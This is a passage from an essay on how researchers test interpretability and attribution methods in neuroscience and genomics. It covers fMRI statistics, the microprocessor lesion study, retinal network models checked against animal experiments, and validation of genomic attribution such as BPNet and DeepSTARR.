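The 2016 paper first said that its results called into question about 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the whole literature. The published correction changed this to "a number of" studies and limited the warning to weakly significant results. Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had used cluster tests with the lax threshold. He thought another 13,000 had made no correction at all, so the problem illustrated by the salmon study was probably more common. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) estimated that at least 10% of studies had used the most problematic cluster test.

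One remedy is a permutation test, which estimates the noise from the data instead of relying on a theoretical description of it. To compare patients with healthy people, researchers shuffle the labels "patient" and "healthy" many times and record the largest cluster after each shuffle. If the groups don't really differ, the true labels are equivalent to a random shuffle, so researchers count a cluster as real only if it is larger than 95% of those recorded. The test worked well in the 2016 comparisons between groups. The single-group version, which randomly flips the signs of people's results, sometimes failed because it assumes that errors are symmetrical. In the 2018 paper, a two-sided test and better data cleaning together brought the error rate back to 5%.

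None of this required a full theory of the blood signal, because the claim was only that the signal in some region changes with the task. Researchers can test that by checking how often their procedure finds a change when there isn't one.

Correcting for multiple comparisons is not enough to justify claims about neurons. In 2001 Nikos Logothetis and colleagues recorded electrical activity and the blood signal together in monkeys, and found that the blood signal followed an area's input and local processing somewhat better than its output. A bright region might therefore be receiving many signals without sending many, and the correction could not reveal this. It also could not justify inferring fear from activity in a region that is active in many other states. Even the statistical result can depend on how researchers analyze the data. In a study published in 2020, 70 teams tested the same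 nine hypotheses on the same fMRI data and disagreed about several of them. This is partly why Méloux and colleagues, whose paper's title refers to the salmon study, think AI interpretability has more fundamental problems than uncorrected multiple comparisons.

### A chip with a known design

The methods in the third case were well understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience tools to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation that tracks all 3,510 of its switching transistors. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation and treated each game as a behaviour of an animal.

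They could judge the results because engineers know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses the result to switch on other parts. Some of these parts, called registers, hold numbers, and another does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, adders are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. A successful analysis would have led towards a description like this.

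To imitate studies of brain damage, Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time. They forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether the game could still draw its first frame:

- 1,565 transistors made no difference.
- 1,560 stopped all three games.
- 200 stopped two games.
- 186 stopped only one.

Transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and none of them is specific to any one game. If only one of the three games needs some operation while starting up, damage to that operation will stop only that game, though a fourth game might need it too. A neuroscientist might have called a transistor in the last group a "Donkey Kong transistor", but that name would be misleading.

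The other analyses also produced results that would look respectable in a paper about the brain.

| Analysis | What it found | What is true of the chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Tuning curves (how often a transistor switches on at each brightness of the latest pixel) | A few transistors strongly tuned to brightness | The tuned examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
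| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between pairs, strong across the group, as in some brain recordings | The interactions are very simple |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality (whether one region's past helps to predict another's future) | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results; in Pitfall, no effect the other way | The effect runs both ways |
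| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both signals exist, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

The last analysis was the most successful and depended most on knowing the answer in advance. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number was the easiest to interpret. They then compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and nobody has a list like that for a brain.

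Most of these results were correct. Some transistors are necessary for starting Donkey Kong, and some switch more often when the pixel is bright. The mathematics of every method was well understood, so a better theory of the methods wouldn't have prevented the mistakes. The mistakes came from inferring that a transistor necessary for a game is specific to that game, or that a transistor whose switching correlates with brightness helps produce it. Neuroscientists have made a similar mistake by taking a large decoder weight as a sign that brain activity at that location carries information.

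Jonas and Kording suggest how to make the lesions more informative. If the chip were running only additions, damage that stopped it would point to the parts that add. It's much harder to find a task that makes a brain do only one thing. They also think better theories of the system would help, since someone who suspected the chip contained adders could look for them.

### Whether a chip can stand in for a brain

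The obvious objection is that a games console isn't much like a brain. *Through a glass, darkly* (2017), in *The Economist*, quotes the machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux, who thinks the 6502 is about as different from a brain as it could be. It handles instructions one after another, while a brain does many things at once. The article also describes a case where studying lesions seems to work, since rats with damage to the hippocampus reliably have trouble recognising objects.

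A blog post with a similar title, *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), objects that a brain isn't a general-purpose machine that loads software. This seems to me the better objection. Donkey Kong is a program in memory, so damaging the processor could not show where it is. Whatever a brain has instead of programs is largely in its wiring, and damaging the wiring might well show which parts of it an ability depends on.

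Jonas and Kording accept many of the differences between brains and the chip. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors, and can sometimes take over from damaged ones. Large brains are also more specialised than the chip. But they argue that the chip should be the easier case, because it is small and predictable, has one type of component, and lets the experimenter record and change everything. This doesn't quite follow, because a method that averages over neighbouring neurons may work in a brain, where neighbours often do similar things, and fail on a chip whose neighbouring transistors don't.

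So the study is weak evidence about how often these methods mislead neuroscientists, but much better evidence that impressive results don't guarantee a correct interpretation. A transistor can have a clean tuning curve for brightness without helping to set the brightness, so a neuroscientist who finds the same curve in a neuron needs some further reason to think the neuron is different.

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes testing neuroscience's methods on a more brain-like system. Artificial networks learn their tasks, spread the work over many simple units, and in some cases predict the activity of real neurons, yet researchers can observe and alter every unit. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, which Lindsay counts as an advantage because analysts who know the answer may steer towards it without noticing.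 Lindsay recommends using a method to form a hypothesis about the network, then running an experiment that could show the hypothesis to be wrong. A method that often leads to correct predictions deserves some trust. Lindsay also warns that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide, and that people can find a story in almost any complicated system.

Others have had more success by starting from a guess about the mechanism. The idea behind the chip study goes back to Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 essay on whether a biologist could fix a radio. In Brown's (2014) retelling, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, the biologist would collect a hundred radios, remove a transistor from each, and test whether the resulting buzz was statistically significant. An engineer would trace the parts and draw a circuit diagram. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*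 responds to Jonas and Kording by applying the engineer's approach to a circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks which way a fruit fly is facing. The study worked out the circuit's effective layout from its connections, then searched for connection strengths that would make it behave as a ring attractor, a loop of neurons in which a patch of activity moves round as the animal turns. The resulting model reproduced the biological circuit's behaviour.

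Lesions can also be informative if researchers use them to choose between rival mechanisms. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons on both sides of the front of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. The two sides might have maintained this activity independently, or each might have needed the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon returned to the pattern it would otherwise have had. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. Either side could therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone would not have shown.

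## Explaining models of the retina and visual cortex, and testing the result on animals

Neuroscientists can train a network to predict how real neurons respond to images, then explain the network instead of the neurons themselves. But as Oh and Jin's argument implies, even a correct explanation of the network may be wrong about the animal. Researchers have tested some of these explanations using electrodes, a drug, and images computed from the network and shown to animals.

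### A circuit for a missing flash

In the retina, light-sensitive cells pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. ON bipolar cells respond when the light gets brighter, and OFF bipolar cells respond when it gets dimmer. Amacrine cells, which are mostly inhibitory, alter the signal on the way. Bipolar and amacrine cells are both interneurons.

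When a light flashes regularly and then stops, some ganglion cells fire a large burst, which physiologists call the omitted stimulus response. The burst comes at a fixed delay after the next flash was due, so if the flashes are 100 milliseconds apart instead of 80, the time from the last flash to the burst is about 20 milliseconds longer. One theory was that bipolar cells oscillate in time with the flashes, but recordings from these cells didn't show this. Another theory, which combined an ON and an OFF pathway, could explain the shift in the start of the burst but not in its peak.

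In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) looked for the mechanism in a network trained to predict how salamander ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. The first of its three layers has eight kinds of unit, each repeated at 36 × 36 positions. The network produced the burst even though it had never been trained on regular flashes.

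To find out which units were responsible, they used integrated gradients with a grey screen as the baseline, and scored the first-layer units instead of the pixels. For a flash that fills the screen, the ganglion cell's firing rate r at time t splits into eight parts, one for each kind of unit c:

r(t) = Σ_c G_c · u_c

Here u_c is how strongly the filter for that kind responds to the last 400 milliseconds of the stimulus. G_c is the ganglion cell's sensitivity to those units, averaged along the path from the grey screen to the stimulus and summed over all positions. The layer has 10,368 units, but a uniform flash drives all units of one kind equally, so eight scores, one per kind, are enough.

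Three kinds of unit mattered. An OFF kind produced most of the small responses to the individual flashes, and two ON kinds produced the burst. The first ON kind has a filter with an early peak and a long tail, so it adds up several recent flashes and contributes more when they come quickly. The second ON kind has a filter with a later peak and responds only to the last flash, so it contributes the same amount at every speed. Faster flashes therefore strengthen the early part of the burst and make its peak come earlier.

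Tanaka and colleagues chose these units only because their scores were large, which is a heuristic. They then built a reduced network from these three kinds of unit alone, and it reproduced both the burst and the shift in its timing. This result is better evidence than the scores, as the second network in the knot study was better evidence than the gradients. It shows that three pathways are enough to produce the effect, but not whether a salamander uses them.

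### Comparing the network with real cells

In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) compared the network's internal units with real interneurons. They had recordings from 7 bipolar cells, 26 amacrine cells and 10 cells that could have been either, all from retinas that the network had never been fitted to. They showed the network the same flickering checkerboard used in the recordings and looked for the unit that best matched each cell.

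Searching for the best match among many units will always produce some resemblance. For comparison, the researchers also matched each recorded cell with the most similar other cell in their set, and the correlations were about as high as those between cells and units. The units were also much the same when the researchers retrained the network from different random starting weights. This is good evidence, obtained without attribution, that the network contains signals like those in a retina. It doesn't show that a unit affects the ganglion cell in the same way as the interneuron it resembles.

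The evidence for the mechanisms themselves was mostly agreement with earlier work:

| Response | Mechanism found in the network | Support from physiology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger flashes cause earlier firing | Delayed inhibition cuts excitation short, and does so more for strong flashes | Agrees with earlier experiments, though the details changed between 2019 and 2023 |
| A burst when a moving bar reverses | Excitation starts the burst, and delayed inhibition keeps its timing fixed | Broadly agrees with a 2014 model based on experiments |
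| Firing shifts ahead of a moving bar | Inhibition suppresses activity at the trailing edge | Broadly agrees with earlier theories |
| A burst when a flash is missing | Three pathways with different timing | None; both studies offered it as a hypothesis |

The first row shows how weak this kind of agreement can be. In 2019, the network seemed to use fast excitation from an OFF pathway, followed by slower inhibition from an ON pathway that cut it short. Tanaka and colleagues called this consistent with all existing experimental facts. In 2023, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found excitation and delayed inhibition within both pathways. They pointed out that in an older experiment, the OFF pathway still showed the effect after a drug blocked the ON pathway. Of the two accounts, only the newer one explains this result, which was already more than ten years old when the 2019 paper came out.

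The circuit for the missing flash changed too. The 2019 version had one OFF and two ON pathways. The 2023 version had two OFF pathways and one ON pathway, whose response to a flash swings first one way and then the other. Each paper accurately described its circuit as a new, testable hypothesis, but the change suggests that neither circuit deserved much confidence before someone tested it.

The network also has known limits. Real ganglion cells distinguish an object moving against its background from movement of the whole scene, but the network learned to do so only when the researchers trained it on films of swimming fish. A single unit in the network can excite some units and inhibit others, while a retinal cell usually does one or the other. The network has only 16 kinds of internal unit, and the retina has more than 50 kinds of interneuron.

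### A drug test in mice

*Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells* (Ebert, Buffet and colleagues, 2024) tested what controls the timing of the burst in the mouse retina. The study used sequences of 12 dark flashes, at rates from 6 to 16 per second, and measured how the delay between the last flash and the burst changed with the interval between flashes. A slope of 1 means that the delay increases by exactly as much as the interval, and a slope of 0 means that the delay is the same at every flash rate.

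Of 143 ON ganglion cells that responded when the flashes ended, 40 shifted their timing with the rhythm. In 12 such cells, the researchers applied strychnine, which blocks the inhibitory transmitter glycine. The burst remained, but the average slope fell from 1.13 to 0.07. Some amacrine cells use glycine, so Ebert and colleagues concluded that inhibition from these cells sets the timing.

They argue that this doesn't fit the 2019 circuit, in which two excitatory inputs set the timing. They instead attribute the timing to a synapse that weakens with use. Fast flashes weaken it, which reduces inhibition and makes the burst come early, while slow flashes let it recover, so inhibition delays the burst. In their simulation, the slope was close to 1 with this synapse and about 0.3 when they held its strength constant.

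There are several reasons not to treat this as a refutation. The recordings came from mice, and salamanders may use a different mechanism. Strychnine acts on the whole retina, so it could have had other effects. In the network studies, "excitatory" describes a unit's net effect on the ganglion cell through every route, so a unit that inhibits an inhibitory unit would count as excitatory. Ebert and colleagues themselves suggest that the units found in 2019 correspond to a mixture of bipolar and amacrine cells.

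A second experiment is harder to explain with the network. Ebert and colleagues' model predicted that the burst would be weaker after 5 flashes than after 12, because the synapse takes several flashes to settle. They found this in the mouse at all but the slowest rate. The salamander network can't reproduce it at these rates, because its connections have fixed strengths and its response depends only on the last 400 milliseconds of the stimulus. At 10 flashes a second, that window holds at most four flashes, so by the time the burst begins, the network's input is the same after 5 flashes as after 12.

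In Maheswaranathan and colleagues' tests, the network's bursts had slopes close to 1, so it got the timing right. If the salamander's retina uses a synapse that weakens with use, the network must have done this some other way, and no attribution method could have found the retina's mechanism in the network. A 2025 review, *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, accepts that glycine-releasing amacrine cells are essential to the shift in timing, but says nobody has identified which ones are involved.

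### Images computed to excite a neuron

Researchers studying the visual cortex have mostly asked an easier question, namely what image makes a given neuron fire most. Activation maximisation answers it for a unit in a network by searching for the image x that maximises

f(x) − λ·R(x)

where f(x) is the unit's output, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The search starts from random noise and repeats one step:

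x ← x + η · (∂f/∂x − λ · ∂R/∂x)

The small number η sets the step size. The gradient is the same as in the first section, but here it is used to change the image instead of to explain it. After each step, the researcher usually rescales the image to a fixed contrast, since otherwise the search could just keep raising the contrast.

Without a penalty, the result is often a speckled pattern that people can't interpret. Researchers therefore penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, blur the gradient, or shift the image slightly between steps. They have often chosen these regularisers by eye, keeping whatever produces recognisable pictures. A recognisable picture is therefore weak evidence of what the unit computes, because a regulariser that favours smooth, natural-looking images strongly enough will produce them whatever the unit computes.

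For a linear unit, the method has a formal ground. If f(x) = w·x and the contrast is fixed, the best image is the unit's own set of weights, w. For other units, the best image can leave out most of what the unit does. Let x₁ be the strength of a striped pattern and x₂ the strength of the same stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and suppose that x₁² + x₂² = 1. Compare two units:

f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = √(x₁² + x₂²)

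Both f and g give their largest possible output, 1, for the image (1, 0). But for the shifted stripes, (0, 1), f gives 0 and g gives 1, because g responds to the stripes wherever they are. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex behave roughly like g. If we showed an animal the image (1, 0) and recorded a strong response, we would confirm that the image excites the neuron, but we wouldn't know whether the neuron was like f or like g.

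### Showing the images to animals

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo tested this approach in three macaques, at 107 recording sites in V4, an area in the middle of the pathway that recognises objects. They started from a network trained to classify photographs and fitted a combination of its units to each site. For natural images, the typical fit explained 89% of the explainable variance, the part of the response that stays the same when the animal sees the same image again.

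They then computed images meant to make each site respond as strongly as possible, and showed them to the monkeys. At a typical site, the response was about 39% above the highest response to any natural image they had tried. Other images, designed to excite one site without exciting the rest, were partly successful. But the fitted networks predicted responses to the synthetic images less well, explaining about 54% of the explainable variance.

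Edgar Walker and colleagues did a similar experiment in mice the same year. They recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex while the mice saw natural images, trained a network on the responses, and used it to compute the most exciting image for individual neurons. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded significantly more than to control images, including ones based on a linear estimate of what each neuron responds to. Many of the computed images contained corners, curves or checkerboards, although textbooks usually describe such neurons as detectors of blurry striped patches.

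These experiments solve the problem of choosing regularisers by eye. If a regulariser produced an attractive but irrelevant picture, the neuron wouldn't respond strongly to it. The neuron's response supports the claim that the image excites it more than the controls do, without relying on any theory of activation maximisation. The claim that no other image would excite it more has less support, because the search might have stopped at a local peak and the experimenters can show only a limited number of images.

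The tests provide very little evidence about how the neuron works. Also in 2019, Carlos Ponce and colleagues found images that strongly activated neurons in a monkey's temporal cortex without modelling those neurons. They showed the monkey a set of computer-generated images, recorded the response to each, combined and altered the most effective ones, and repeated the process. If trial and error can find such an image, finding one with a network model is weak evidence that the model works like the brain.

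*A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* (2024) computes such stimuli for mouse ganglion cells and makes a similar distinction. It says the search shows *what* a cell encodes, comparison with natural scenes suggests *why* that might be useful, and learning *how* the cell does it requires targeted experiments on circuits.

In 2025 Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used a network fitted to a mouse's visual cortex to separate which features each neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. They compared the results with a map of the same mouse's synapses, made with an electron microscope. Neurons with similar preferred features were connected more often than you would expect from how close their branches were. Similar positions in the visual field didn't predict connections beyond what that closeness predicted. The network had been fitted without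 the synapse map, so the comparison was an independent test of something inside the model. The result supports a rule about which neurons tend to connect, but it doesn't establish the mechanism behind any one response.

The findings of 2026 studies of retinal networks are still closer to hypotheses. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) looks for groups of units that together drive a ganglion cell, and uses them to predict which interneurons do the same. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) includes an analysis of all 36 ganglion cells in a recording, where the network's predictions had a median correlation of 0.42 with the measured responses, or 0.60 after correcting for noise. Even the higher figure leaves 64% of the variance unexplained, so a perfect explanation of this network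 would miss a large part of what a typical cell does.

### Understanding the network and understanding the brain

In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson responds to the common criticism that modelling the brain with a deep network is just "replacing one black box with another". Thompson argues that what counts as a black box depends on what you want to know, since every weight in a network can be inspected. Thompson also distinguishes understanding a theory from understanding a phenomenon, and notes that someone can fully understand a wrong theory.

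In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner use a similar distinction to answer the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who argues that neuroscientists must choose between models that predict well and models that help them understand. Crook and Kästner agree that accurate models are usually harder to understand. But they think scientists want to understand the brain, and that a model scientists only partly understand can still help them do that.

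They give the example of a system whose behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two numbers. He does the sum perfectly, but the model's predictions are poor. Alice's model includes all five factors. She makes mistakes using it and always leaves one factor out, yet she predicts the behaviour better than Bob. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands the system better.

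The example answers Chirimuuta, but it assumes that the five inputs to Alice's model approximate the five real factors. We usually don't know whether the same is true of a network fitted to recordings. The salamander network predicts when the burst will come, but someone who understood every weight in it still wouldn't have known what strychnine would do.

Crook and Kästner say that someone understands a phenomenon to the extent that they can roughly predict it, answer a wide range of questions about it, and intervene to control it. By this standard, Bashivan and colleagues gained some understanding of V4, since they could raise a site's activity at will. But they did this by changing what the monkey saw. Testing an account of the mechanism requires changing the circuit, as strychnine did.

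The research strategy that Crook and Kästner recommend takes this into account:

1. Train a network on a task that matters to the animal.
2. Compare its behaviour with what is already known about the animal.
3. Use interpretability methods to work out how the network does the task.
4. Turn the result into hypotheses about the brain.
5. Test them with ordinary neuroscience.

They say the third step is the most uncertain, but the fifth can catch its errors, which fits Duede's view that a conjecture needs a justification separate from its origin. Their main example had only partly reached the fifth step. Willeke and colleagues computed the most exciting images for V4 neurons in macaques and found groups of neurons that preferred eye-like shapes, fur, grids or curves. The images looked strikingly like those preferred by units in a network trained to classify photographs. Willeke and colleagues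 proposed using the network to predict how V4 neurons respond to boundaries between colours, which experimenters could then check in monkeys.

### Several networks for one set of recordings

Different networks can fit the same recordings equally well, so the recordings alone may not be enough to identify the mechanism. Tanaka and colleagues recognised this and hoped that networks with different starting weights or designs would all reduce to the same small circuit, even if their other details varied. They left the question for later work.

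The later finding that retrained networks develop similar units is encouraging, but those networks shared a design, so they could all be wrong in the same way. For example, the design did not allow for synapses that weaken with use, so no amount of retraining could produce one.

A more informative test would be to find a stimulus to which two models respond differently and show it to the animal. Tanaka and colleagues suggest doing this with a complex model and a simpler one. Such a stimulus already exists for the missing flash. At 10 flashes a second, the 2019 and 2023 circuits both predict the same burst after 5 flashes as after 12, while Ebert and colleagues' model predicts a weaker one after 5. The experiment has been done in mice, so the next step would be to repeat it in salamanders, whose retinas the two circuits were meant to explain.

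## Attribution in genomics

Explanations are easier to test in genomics than in the salamander's retina, where someone has to alter a living circuit. Genome researchers can change a single letter of a cell's DNA and measure what the cell does differently, so they can run experiments to test claims based on attribution scores. A few groups have done this, but most haven't, and a 2026 audit gives reasons to worry about the untested claims.

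DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T. Genes are the stretches that a cell copies into RNA, and other stretches control how often it copies them. Proteins called transcription factors do much of this controlling. Each tends to attach to a short pattern of letters, its binding motif. The motif of GATA1, for example, is about six letters long. Biologists call a stretch an enhancer if the transcription factors that attach there raise a gene's activity.

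Knowing a protein's motif isn't enough to predict where it binds. A particular six-letter sequence occurs by chance about once in 4⁶ = 4,096 letters, or roughly 700,000 times in a genome of three billion, and the protein doesn't bind at many of those sites. Whether it binds depends partly on the surrounding letters, including motifs for other proteins. Neural networks can learn this context, and biologists use attribution to find out what the networks learned.

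DNA also avoids some of the problems that attribution has with photographs. Changing one letter of a DNA sequence still leaves an ordinary sequence, whereas putting a grey square on a photograph makes it a strange one. The same motif occurs thousands of times, so researchers can average many noisy maps instead of relying on one.

### From binding data to motifs

*Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) examines how the arrangement of motifs affects the binding of four transcription factors, Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, in mouse embryonic stem cells.

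Their experiment, ChIP-nexus, collects the pieces of DNA to which a given protein is bound. An enzyme then trims the loose end of each piece until it reaches the protein. Sequencing the trimmed ends shows where the protein was bound, to the exact base, and the pattern of these ends is called the protein's footprint. The older method, ChIP-seq, lacks the trimming step and is less precise. At Sox2 motifs, for instance, ChIP-seq showed a signal for both Sox2 and Oct4, while ChIP-nexus showed a sharp footprint only for Sox2.

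Avsec and colleagues found 147,974 regions, each 1,000 DNA letters long, where at least one of the four proteins bound. They trained a convolutional network, BPNet, to predict the footprints from the DNA sequence alone. On chromosomes held out of training, BPNet located the peaks about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It was worse at predicting the total amount of binding in a region, with a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeats. They had expected this, since the total may also depend on how the cell packs its DNA.

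Next they used DeepLIFT to score every letter's contribution to each protein's predicted footprint. A program called TF-MoDISco turned these scores into motifs:

1. It picks out short stretches with high scores.
2. It aligns the stretches and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. For each cluster, it averages the scores of the four letters at each position. The result is a motif that shows how much each letter contributes, whereas a traditional motif shows how often each letter occurs.

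The researchers then scanned the scores in all the regions for places that matched a motif.

Of the 51 patterns that TF-MoDISco found, 18 were unusually long, and over 80% of these overlapped known repeats. Most were remnants of retrotransposons, virus-like pieces of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome. Copies of the same ancestor are identical at nearly every letter, so a program that looks for frequent patterns will report the whole stretch, whereas the contribution scores singled out a short part of it.

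The researchers chose 11 representative motifs from the other 33 patterns and located 241,005 instances of them. These motifs included ones for Zic3 and Esrrb, two stem-cell proteins that the experiment hadn't measured. Five networks trained on different subsets of the regions yielded largely the same motifs.

Two comparisons suggest that these results hold in real cells and are not just a good description of a mistaken network. On chromosomes held out of training, the sites that BPNet identified had footprints more often than the sites found by standard motif-scanning programs. This evidence is limited because footprints are the same kind of data that BPNet was trained on. The second comparison used an earlier experiment in which another group had removed Oct4 or Sox2 from cells and recorded where the DNA became harder to reach. The affected regions contained more of BPNet's top-ranked Oct4-Sox2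 and Sox2 sites than of the standard programs' top-ranked sites. DeepLIFT comes with no proof that its high scores mark working binding sites, but in this case the evidence from cells suggests that they often do.

### The turn of the helix

DNA is a twisted ladder that makes a full turn about every 10.5 letters, so sites 21 letters apart face the same way, while sites 16 letters apart face nearly opposite ways. Avsec and colleagues found that Nanog's motifs tend to lie at multiples of about 10.5 letters, which puts them on the same side of the DNA. The "soft syntax" in their title refers to this preference for some distances, as opposed to a single fixed distance. The strict spacings they found were mainly due to retrotransposons, whose copies carry the same motifs at the same distances.

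They also used BPNet as a stand-in for an experiment. They varied the distance between two motifs and recorded how the second motif changed the predicted footprint at the first:

effect at distance d = footprint height with the second motif d letters away / footprint height without it

An effect of 1.5 at a given distance would mean that the second motif raises the predicted footprint by 50%. The predictions suggested that the help between proteins is often unequal, so that A makes it easier for B to bind but gets less help in return.

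The researchers then used CRISPR to make point mutations in the cells' own DNA and checked the predicted relationships. In a talk, Kundaje, one of the project's two senior scientists, presented the mutations as validation of the syntax between Nanog and Sox2. Most attribution studies lack this kind of test, which can show that the network's predictions are wrong. A point mutation disables a motif without moving it, though, so it can show that Nanog's binding at one place depends on a nearby Sox2 motif, but not that a distance of 21 letters works better than 16.

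The claim about the helix has separate support. *MEPP*, which describes a motif-analysis program, includes a study of Nanog sites in mouse stem cells that used ChIP-seq data and over three million sequences to examine where other motifs lie around the Nanog motifs that Nanog binds. Sox2 motifs were enriched at intervals of about 10 letters. This pattern was harder to see in a simple count of Sox2 motifs that ignored how strongly Nanog bound. A different analysis of a different kind of data therefore found the same periodic spacing, although both studies only observed the spacing that evolution has left in the genome.

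A more direct test would be to insert five letters between two Nanog sites, which turns one to the far side of the helix, and then insert five or six more to bring it back. If the claim is right, binding should weaken after the first insertion and recover after the second. Cells would be unlikely to show this result if the claim rested on an artefact of the network.

The motifs that attribution finds also depend on what the network learned to predict. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* (2025) compared networks trained on protein binding with a network trained on accessibility, meaning how easily an enzyme can reach the DNA. Attribution recovered the expected motifs for Oct4, Sox2, Klf4 and Zic3 from both kinds of network, but it did not recover Nanog's from the accessibility network. This suggests that Nanog's motif does little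 to predict accessibility, but someone who had explained only that network might have concluded that Nanog had no motif worth reporting.

### Synthetic enhancers and missing proteins

Researchers can also test a network by using it to design DNA that doesn't exist in nature. Almeida and colleagues trained DeepSTARR to predict how strongly stretches of DNA act as enhancers in fruit-fly cells. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the measurements, according to the review *AI-Assisted Rational Design and Activity Prediction of Biological Elements*. The group extracted motifs from the network, along with rules about the letters around them and the distances between them. They tested these rules by mutating thousands of fly and human enhancers. They also designed new enhancers to have particular strengths, and the review reports activities from 0.8 to 630.

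The two tests support different claims. If a designed enhancer works, the network's predictions hold for sequences unlike any it was trained on. But a designer can produce a working enhancer without attribution, by generating many sequences and keeping those with the right predicted strength. The mutations are better evidence for the rules, because each one changes a feature that is important according to a rule. *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in the mouse embryo* (2026) extends the design test to living animals, using networks to guide the design of enhancers for particular tissues and then testing them in mouse embryos.

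In *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements*, Hu, Horlbeck and colleagues (2025) tested a network, seq2PRINT, by removing a protein. The network predicts footprints of many sizes, from those of single transcription factors to those of nucleosomes, the protein spools that DNA winds around. It learns from accessibility data, which are much easier to collect than separate binding data for each protein. In a human liver-cancer cell line, predicted and observed footprints had a correlation of 0.75.

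The attribution scores sometimes linked a footprint to letters outside it. One footprint depended both on the motif beneath it and on a neighbouring motif for another protein, NFYB. NFYB leaves only a weak footprint, so a search for footprints could easily have missed it. The researchers also trained a second model to predict from the scores where each protein binds, and this model outperformed earlier methods. This is the kind of track record reliabilists ask for, because the predictions can be checked against binding experiments.

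For the removal test, they scrambled the motif of the protein CTCF in the network's input and compared the predicted changes with those observed in cells that had lost CTCF. The predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.93 when averaged over many sites, and 0.66 at the median site. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions account for about 86% of the variation in the average pattern but only 44% at a typical site. A biologist could therefore rely on the network to predict CTCF's usual effect, but should be more careful about its predictions for CTCF next to a particular gene.

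This test directly checks only the network's response to an edit, not the attribution scores. But the two are closely related in genomics, because in-silico mutagenesis (occlusion for DNA) scores letters by the network's response to such edits.

### An audit of the field

These are some of the best-tested studies. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, looked at ordinary practice. They searched for papers from 2010 to 2025 that applied explanation methods to genomic data, found 3,575, and had a language model extract how each one had used and checked its method:

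- 86% used a single explanation method.
- Nearly half judged the results by eye.
- Most showed between one and three examples in which the explanation matched known biology, and typically didn't say how many others they had looked at.
- 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested an explanation in a laboratory.

One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the model's answers overall, and with 96% of those about validation. That 4% error rate is larger than the measured 2.81% share of laboratory tests, so the true share could be a few times higher or lower, though it would still be small. The search terms were also broad, including "attention mechanism" and "protein", so the sample covers much more than attributions for DNA.

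Attribution findings can sometimes be checked without a laboratory test. In *Promoter sequence and architecture determine expression variability*, Einarsson, Salvatore and colleagues (2022) studied promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. They trained a network to distinguish promoters whose activity varies a lot between people from those whose activity varies little. DeepLIFT and motif clustering linked binding sites for the ETS family of transcription factors to stable promoters. The researchers then counted predicted ETS sites directly and found that promoters with more of them varied less, whatever their average activity. That association doesn't depend on DeepLIFT. They also suggest that having several ETS sites makes a promoter more stable, but testing that would require an experiment that adds or removes sites.

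Zhou and colleagues also ran a benchmark using three large networks already trained on DNA (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3). They trained each network further to predict whether a given protein binds a sequence. Of the five proteins they chose, CTCF and MAX have long, clear motifs and were meant to be easy. GATA1 has a short motif. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a network might recognise the region without learning the motif.

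One study applied five attribution methods: DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, in-silico mutagenesis, LIME, and the categorical Jacobian, which measures how changing one position affects the network's predictions at others. The methods often disagreed. The average rank correlation between two methods was highest for in-silico mutagenesis and LIME, at 0.373, and slightly negative for integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian.

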